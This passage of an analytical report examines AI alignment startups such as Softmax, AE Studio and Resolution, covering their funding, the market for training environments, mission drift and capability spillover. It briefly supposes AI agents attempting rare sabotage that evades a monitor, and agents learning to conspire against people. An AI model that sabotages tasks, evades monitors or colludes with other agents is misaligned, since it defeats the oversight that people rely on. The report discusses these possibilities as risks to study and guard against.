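The mathematical case for red is less clear than Agarwal suggests. Agarwal argues that red is usually the better choice even for someone who values other people's lives, because one vote matters to others only if the other votes are tied. Suppose there are 100 other voters. If exactly 50 press blue, one more blue vote saves those 50 people. If fewer than 50 do, the extra blue voter dies without saving anyone. The table compares two assumptions about the other voters.

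| Assumption about the other 100 voters | Chance of a 50–50 tie | Other lives saved on average by pressing blue | Chance of dying by pressing blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number of blue votes from 0 to 100 is equally likely | 1.0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Each person chooses at random, as if tossing a coin | 8.0% | 4.0 | 46% |

For a voter who values every life equally, the two buttons are exactly as good as each other under the first assumption, and blue is much better under the second. If the voter expects nearly everyone to press red, red is better. This supports Agarwal's broader argument that the right choice depends on the kind of population the voter belongs to.

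Agarwal proposes training models in social situations where bargaining, reputation and broken promises have real consequences, and calls this Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution. Language models got better at programming when developers could run the code they wrote and reward what worked, and Agarwal hopes social games could provide similar feedback about cooperation. The essay reports no model trained this way, so it provides little evidence about whether Softmax's games would make an AI treat people better. A model's answer to a hypothetical poll also may not predict its behaviour.

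Most of the company's other publications are also essays. Softmax's *Essays and research* includes two by Shear and Bloomin from October 2026, one about where trust in AI comes from and one surveying approaches to alignment. A July 2025 talk in Softmax's *Media* gives a technical overview of how the company uses reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation.

### From simulations to online leagues

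Softmax launched as partly a research lab and partly a business. In June 2025, Shear compared it to a drug company and said it might sell its infrastructure if that proved valuable. The company has since turned much of this infrastructure into a public games platform.

By autumn 2026, Softmax's home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, invited people to enter leagues with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. The agent writes a program that plays the game, then uses match reports to improve it. Users can compare Claude with OpenAI's Codex, test different instructions or memory systems, or train their own model. They can also design games, called *coworlds*, and publish them on Softmax's servers for free.

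Softmax's early agents learned from rewards in a simulation, while many of the new players on the platform are programs that people and language models revise between matches. This is closer to how businesses use AI, but what the programs learn may be less relevant to the original theory, which was about agents that grow into their roles.

One of the leagues is for the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes four crates onto marked squares but can't pull them. One wrong push can make a level impossible. Each match has six new levels, each limited to 200 moves. Softmax has criticised today's AI training for relying on static, single-player problems. Sokoban's levels change, but it is also a single-player game. Softmax's *Sokoban* showed only seven programs after more than 770 rounds, and five of them belonged to users whose first names and initials match those of Softmax staff. This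 league looks more like an internal test than a popular product, though other leagues may be busier.

### Founders, staff and money

Since the launch, Adam Goldstein has become a Softmax board member with the title "Founder Emeritus", while Shear remains chief executive and Bloomin is still at the company. The change probably happened by May 2026, when Deep Tech Week named only Shear and Bloomin as co-founders. Softmax gives no reason for Goldstein's new role, but credits him with bringing the idea of organic alignment into its research on groups of agents. David Langer, who runs the investment firm Lionheart Ventures, also sits on the board.

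The company has grown from ten people to 23, including Shear and Bloomin. Its staff include reinforcement learning researchers, a game engine developer and a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. At the $250,000 a year per person assumed earlier, 23 full-time employees would cost $5.75 million a year before computing costs. Guide Labs' entire seed round would cover that for about 19 months. Softmax was still recruiting in 2026, so its backers have probably given it more than a typical seed round, or it spends less per person.

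Softmax describes itself as an independent research lab supported by "a small group of individuals and organizations" that share its goal. Its website lists no prices or customers, so these backers, who include venture capital firms, are probably paying for most of the work.

Businesses that run teams of AI agents are one possible market. A Luma event listing, *Building Games with AI, for AI*, advertised a talk by Shear on using games to "train and align AI teams within companies". A business with separate agents for writing, testing and approving software might want to know which ones work well together. Before paying, it would need evidence that success in a game predicts success at work, and Softmax has not published any.

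### The market for training environments

AI labs are the more obvious customers, because they already buy *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated tasks in which an agent acts, receives a score and learns from it. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups and found that a shortage of varied, high-quality tasks had become an important limit on training. Without enough of these tasks, a lab may waste much of the extra computing it buys for reinforcement learning.

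Many environments are copies of ordinary software. In a copy of a food-delivery site, for example, an agent can practise ordering meals without placing real orders. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies selling environments and put the usual price of a copied website at about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, three hundred would cost $6 million, but each is a one-time purchase, so the seller has to keep producing new ones.

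Estimates of the market's size are rough. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic, probably the largest buyer, was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and projected that this would grow three to five times into 2026. If it started at $50 million, that would mean $150 million to $250 million. Wing invests in this market, so it has reason to be optimistic. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed, but not necessarily committed to, spending more than $1 billion. Several other labs are also buying, so annual sales are probably at least in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

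Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reported that the nine-person company sold finance environments to four leading American AI labs. Halluminate said its sales were running at a mid-eight-figure annual rate. If that means $50 million, its annual sales were about $5.6 million per employee and more than two-thirds of the $73 million in revenue calculated earlier for a tenfold return on Guide Labs. None of the seven alignment startups has reported similar sales.

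Investors have backed other sellers too. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported that the company raised the money from the venture firm 8VC, from Wing, and from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, wrote that Plato simulates whole jobs and that its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief.

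The Information argued that these businesses lacked a lasting defence against competitors. Labs also build environments themselves, and larger suppliers have started buying smaller ones. In July 2026, Mercor, a large supplier of training data, bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

Softmax has the right technical skills for this market, but its games differ from the products that are selling. A lab can see why practising financial analysis might make an agent better at it. Softmax has to show that an agent that learns to share resources in a game set on an asteroid will also negotiate or cooperate better elsewhere. The company promises on its home page that these skills carry over, but gives no test results there.

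Labs want material from games. OpenAI offered $500 million for General Intuition's video game recordings, according to *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026). General Intuition declined and later sought funding at a $2 billion valuation. But it has access to two billion clips of people playing each year, and Softmax would need far more players to collect anything comparable.

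The way labs buy environments could still help Softmax make a sale. Individual researchers and teams at Anthropic often make their own deals with suppliers, according to The Information, whereas OpenAI has a central team for data suppliers. One interested researcher at Anthropic might therefore be enough for a small first contract. That researcher could also try the games without paying, because Softmax's game software is free to download.

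## How the search for customers changes the research

A startup can lose its research agenda through a series of choices that each seem reasonable, without anyone deciding to give it up. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post that accompanied Apollo Research's move to a public benefit corporation in 2026, calls this "getting pulled sideways".

### How an agenda drifts

Take the lab described earlier, with ten employees, 128 rented chips and a runway of 20 months:

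1. The founders have about 14 months before they must start raising money again.
2. Investors will ask whether anyone wants what the company makes. A signed contract answers that question much better than a promising theory.
3. The founders therefore give priority to the result that a customer could use soonest. Software that speeds up training might come before a better test for deception.
4. They hire people to deliver it. Engineers who make training faster are often not the people who would study deception.
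5. The new staff propose projects that suit their skills, customers ask for improvements, and the next investors pay for growth in the product that already sells. The original project now needs a special justification.

The Apollo post gives examples. A company that sells safety evaluations to AI labs may find that the labs also want capability tests and reinforcement learning environments, which bring in more money. Another may find the labs too small a market and start making products for ordinary businesses, with no clear reason to think the work will help with more advanced AI.

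Founders can defend moving staff from alignment research to a product as a way to pay for alignment work later, and sometimes they will be right. Suppose a ten-person lab has a 10% chance of raising another round if everyone works on alignment, and a 70% chance if half of them build a product. The new round would pay for 20 people for two years.

| Plan | Alignment work before the round | Share of staff on alignment afterwards | Expected alignment work afterwards | Total |
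|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 16.7 person-years | 100% | 4.0 person-years | 20.7 person-years |
| Half on a product | 8.3 | 50% | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| Half on a product, then drift | 8.3 | 25% | 7.0 | 15.3 |

On these invented numbers, the product helps alignment only if at least 44% of the larger company still works on alignment after the funding round. The founders can't know that share when they choose the product, because it depends on later hiring.

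Founders may also misjudge how the search for customers is changing their research. *Why AI safety should be for-profit* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as fearing that founders can easily rationalise each step and end up on a path that is hard to leave. SynthLabs' move into mathematics problems and Tilde's into optimizers fit this pattern, although neither company has publicly said that investors or customers caused the change.

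### Where founders can resist

Patient investors would ease the early pressure to find customers. Rosenblatt, the chief executive of the consulting firm AE Studio, conceded in a forum comment that safety startups might optimise for whatever appeals to investors, but hoped that investors interested in AI safety would take a longer view than most. Some may, but a fund with a safety theme can still want ordinary returns. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator who runs one such fund, the Safe AI Fund, wrote in *How profits can drive AI safety* that investors in safety startups are "chasing returns". Among the seven companies, Softmax seems to have had the most patient backers, since it has kept growing without publicly known customers. Even so, it has turned much of its research infrastructure into a public platform.

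Founders can look for a product whose improvements for customers also make advanced AI safer. The Apollo post calls monitoring of AI agents the clearest candidate, because many businesses will want it and much of the knowledge gained should carry over to more capable systems. The post also says that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

Benefit-corporation status helps mainly when an investor objects to research that earns nothing. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives them a legal defense for spending money on alignment, but it neither requires them to spend a particular amount nor makes the company's money last longer. In a private company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance.

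There is little evidence that the status has kept a small alignment company to its original purpose. Apollo Research adopted it too recently to judge. British company law has no equivalent category, so any such commitment at Aligned AI would depend on the company's own rules. Its later products still moved towards chatbot filters. OpenAI had a stronger safeguard, because a non-profit controlled it. *Why AI safety should be for-profit* cites OpenAI as evidence against its own case, reporting that the company had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement by 2024 and lost about half of its safety researchers that year.

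Founders could also put off choosing a legal form. The Apollo post suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration. The money would then become an investment if the research had led to a product and a donation if it hadn't. This would help researchers who discover early that their work won't sell, but not a company that discovers it after three years.

### Arguments for and against selling alignment work

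*Why AI safety should be for-profit* argues that companies improve safety when unsafe products cost them money. For example, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok's image generator after California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised pictures of real people. The post predicts that such pressure will create a safety industry, much as expensive data breaches created a large market for cybersecurity. The Grok example supports the claim that legal pressure changes what companies do, but not the claim that it creates a market, because xAI responded with its own restrictions and the post doesn't report that it bought anything from a safety startup.

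*AI safety needs startups* (Mawby and Landes, 2026) argues that "revenue is a reality check" because a team funded by grants can work on the wrong problem for years if it keeps persuading grantmakers, while a company soon finds out if nobody wants its product. Lysander Mawby is building an AI safety company, and Josh Landes works at BlueDot, which trains people to start such companies.

Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, argues in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* that customers usually care about improving their own lives and not about whether a purchase makes the world better. Woods thinks non-profits distort incentives only slightly, because their funders usually want to improve the world too. Woods recommends trying a non-profit first and starting a company only if the few funders who could pay for the work have turned it down.

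Mawby and Landes answer that researchers have bad incentives of their own, such as to publish at prestigious conferences and please grantmakers. They also think mission drift can be good if the original mission was a mistake.

Both sides have a point, because startups learn a lot from sales about some failures and almost nothing about others. Suppose a customer's AI agents take 100,000 actions a year and attempt sabotage once in every million actions. The customer has about a 90% chance of going a year without any sabotage attempts. So a monitor that caught every routine mistake but missed all sabotage would probably get excellent reviews.

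Commercial work therefore helps with the worst risks only if methods developed for common failures also work on rare ones. The Apollo post accepts that its argument depends on this. Its example is access controls, which protect a company from malicious employees and could also restrain a misaligned AI. Its argument excludes most theoretical research and most AI governance work, where it expects market feedback to do harm. Ralston also concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned AI.

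A commenter on the Apollo post thought founders should worry less about the first product, since they could build whatever sold and return to safety work a year later with more money and a larger team. The earlier calculation shows when this would work, but by the end of that year many of the staff and investors would have joined for the first product.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund stopped making grants, after giving about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months. Mawby and Landes argue that a company with a good business case can replace one lost investor with another, which would make commercial funding more secure than grants. But a startup without customers relies on investors just as a non-profit relies on donors, and most of the seven companies have no publicly known paying customers.

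Companies can also reach AI systems outside the largest labs. Mawby and Landes compare this to card payments, where shops, payment processors and card networks can all help stop fraud before money leaves a bank. A request to an AI model likewise passes through filters, monitoring tools and sometimes a router like Martian's, and companies can add a safety check at each step. This argument is good for protecting the public from misuse and errors in deployed products, but weaker for dealing with a model that behaves dangerously inside a lab before its release.

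Apart from drift and capability spillover, the main objection to commercial work is secrecy. A company has a reason to hide a method that its rivals could copy, as Aligned AI did with ACE in 2023. Mawby and Landes reply that the research might not exist without the company, and that some companies share their work, as Volvo did with its patent for the three-point seatbelt. Their reply assumes that startups bring new people and money into the field. If a founder would otherwise have done the same research at a university, the public has lost access to it. Guide Labs, Tilde and SynthLabs have given away models, code or data, so secrecy seems to have been a smaller problem at these companies than drift.

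### Does alignment work speed up dangerous AI?

Capability spillover is the effect by which work begun for safety also makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper. It could make a commercial success worse for safety than a failure. For a faster training method or a better training environment to do harm on balance, all of these would have to be true:

- A leading developer adopts it and would not soon have found something as good elsewhere.
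- The developer uses the gain to build more capable models sooner, instead of saving money.
- Safety researchers lose more from having less time than they gain from better tools and models to study.
- This loss is greater than the benefit of any safety work that the product pays for.

A rough calculation helps with the first two conditions. If the computing power that a lab uses for training grows fourfold every year, a method that makes training 20% faster brings its schedule forward by:

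log(1.2) ÷ log(4) = 0.13 years, or about 48 days

That was the best training result claimed for Tilde's MoMoE software. Any acceleration from MoMoE would have shrunk once labs could use the free program that overtook it. An idea that nobody else would have found for years could do more harm, especially if AI systems were already helping to design their successors.

Training environments may have a larger effect, because a shortage of good ones is already holding some labs back. But dozens of companies sell them, so one more supplier of copied websites probably changes little. Softmax's games are harder to replace. If they taught agents to cooperate in new situations, labs would gain a valuable ability that they had struggled to train, but it might also help agents conspire against people. The objection to Softmax's work is therefore strongest if its agents learn to cooperate with one another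 but don't also treat people well.

Defenders have answered the spillover argument in several ways. One reader of *AI safety needs startups* saw AI's errors as a useful brake on its development, but a co-author doubted that fixing them would change much, since money and national security would drive the race anyway. Another reader, who thought that AI safety companies had a very bad record of keeping to their mission, was told that avoiding startups altogether would be too cautious, given estimates that capabilities research receives about 250 times as much funding as safety research.

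AE Studio's 2024 essay, *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, similarly called any extra capabilities progress from safety startups "functionally negligible" beside existing investment. It also cited AE Studio's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. The survey is weak evidence that spillover is harmless. Almost any useful research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so a researcher could reject a rule against all such research and still worry about a particular project.

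A few people can have an unusually important idea, so the size of the capabilities field is not a complete answer either. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing the most capable AI systems over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning. The obvious example is training on human feedback, which made language models better behaved and easier to sell.

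AE Studio now says on its website that lasting alignment must make a model more capable. Otherwise, it argues, later improvements to the model will remove the alignment. If this is right, alignment researchers can't avoid making models more capable, and should judge a method by how much safety it provides. But a company could use the same argument to justify almost any product that improves a model, so it would need to show that the safety benefit is real.

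Non-profits have the same problem. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, researchers joining a non-profit that uses AI to automate alignment research wrote that they had worried its work might improve AI capabilities. Their best guess was that the non-profit would avoid research likely to do so.

Spillover alone is a fairly weak argument against most of the products described here, since other suppliers would soon have provided something similar. But founders who work on such products have less time for alignment. If five researchers spend two years on a faster optimizer that has no effect on AI risk, the field loses ten person-years of alignment work.

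### AE Studio's consulting model

AE Studio pays for alignment research partly with profits from building software for other companies. It started in 2016 and has about 150 staff and no outside investors. Its clients have included Samsung, Berkshire Hathaway and Goodfire, according to its job advertisement *Alignment Scientist Engineer*.

AE Studio originally planned to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces, which it hoped would eventually make people clever enough to solve problems such as alignment. In December 2023, it announced that it was expanding its alignment research because advanced AI seemed likely to arrive sooner than it had expected. The firm could make this large change without persuading investors to accept it or finding customers for the new research.

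AE Studio's main stated reason for funding alignment research through consulting is freedom from investors. Without them, it says, "no one tells us to stop funding alignment research". *AE and AI Alignment* adds that a profitable consulting business removes the financial incentive to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. AE Studio's enthusiasm for startups is therefore slightly odd, since it has avoided the investors that most startups need.

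Consulting profits can support only a modest research team. If 150 employees each brought in $200,000 a year and the firm kept 10% as profit, it would have $3 million, enough for 12 researchers at $250,000 each. At a 3% margin, the firm could afford fewer than four. A consultancy also has to keep most of its staff on client work.

AE Studio has other sources of money for its research. It founded a non-profit, the AI Alignment Foundation, whose funders include the UK AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic. Its website describes the alignment team as "grant-funded", so consulting may cover only part of the cost. Three US government marketplaces have also approved its alignment work for purchase, though this doesn't show that any agency has bought it. Regular defence contracts could put new pressure on what the team studies.

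### Sequent, now Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus started a non-profit called Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. One of the founders, Geoffrey Irving, had been the institute's chief scientist. The founders renamed the non-profit Resolution two weeks later because a friend's software-verification startup had launched as Sequent about a month before them, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

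Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution wants stronger reasons to believe it would be safe. It combines mathematical theory with experiments and plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders wanted one large organisation so that researchers in different fields could combine partial results. It can also spread the cost of the security that labs may demand before sharing their newest models, and it gives funders one place to send large sums.

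The founders also explained why they didn't join an AI lab. They want to be free to say so loudly if they find mainly obstacles to alignment ("We might need to yell"). They also think that safety research inside labs has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work on current models would pull them in the same direction. Research at startups drifts in much the same way, but at a lab the cause would be the employer's immediate needs.

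Resolution's launch post doesn't discuss starting a venture-backed company instead of a non-profit, but much of its work is the kind of theory that even the Apollo post calls unsuitable for such a company. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be dangerous. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new non-profit, has similarly committed to sharing ideas early. According to RESI, its founders include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it.

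*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. The grant is more than eight times the published rounds of Aligned AI, Martian and Guide Labs combined. It is an exception to the argument, often made by supporters of startups, that venture capital is larger and faster than philanthropy. Of the grant, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing. If Resolution employed 60 people at $300,000 each and spent as much again on computing, it could run for three years on the guaranteed money alone, without needing to find a customer.

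Few research groups could raise this much. Resolution's founders had already run a large government grant programme and led well-known research teams. A first-time founder might find a small seed round easier to get. Resolution also depends on a single funder at first, so it could lose its funding suddenly, as happened to others when FTX collapsed. It hopes to raise money from others later, and expects the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing to become major donors to AI safety. Much of that wealth would depend on the success of labs that Resolution may want to criticise.
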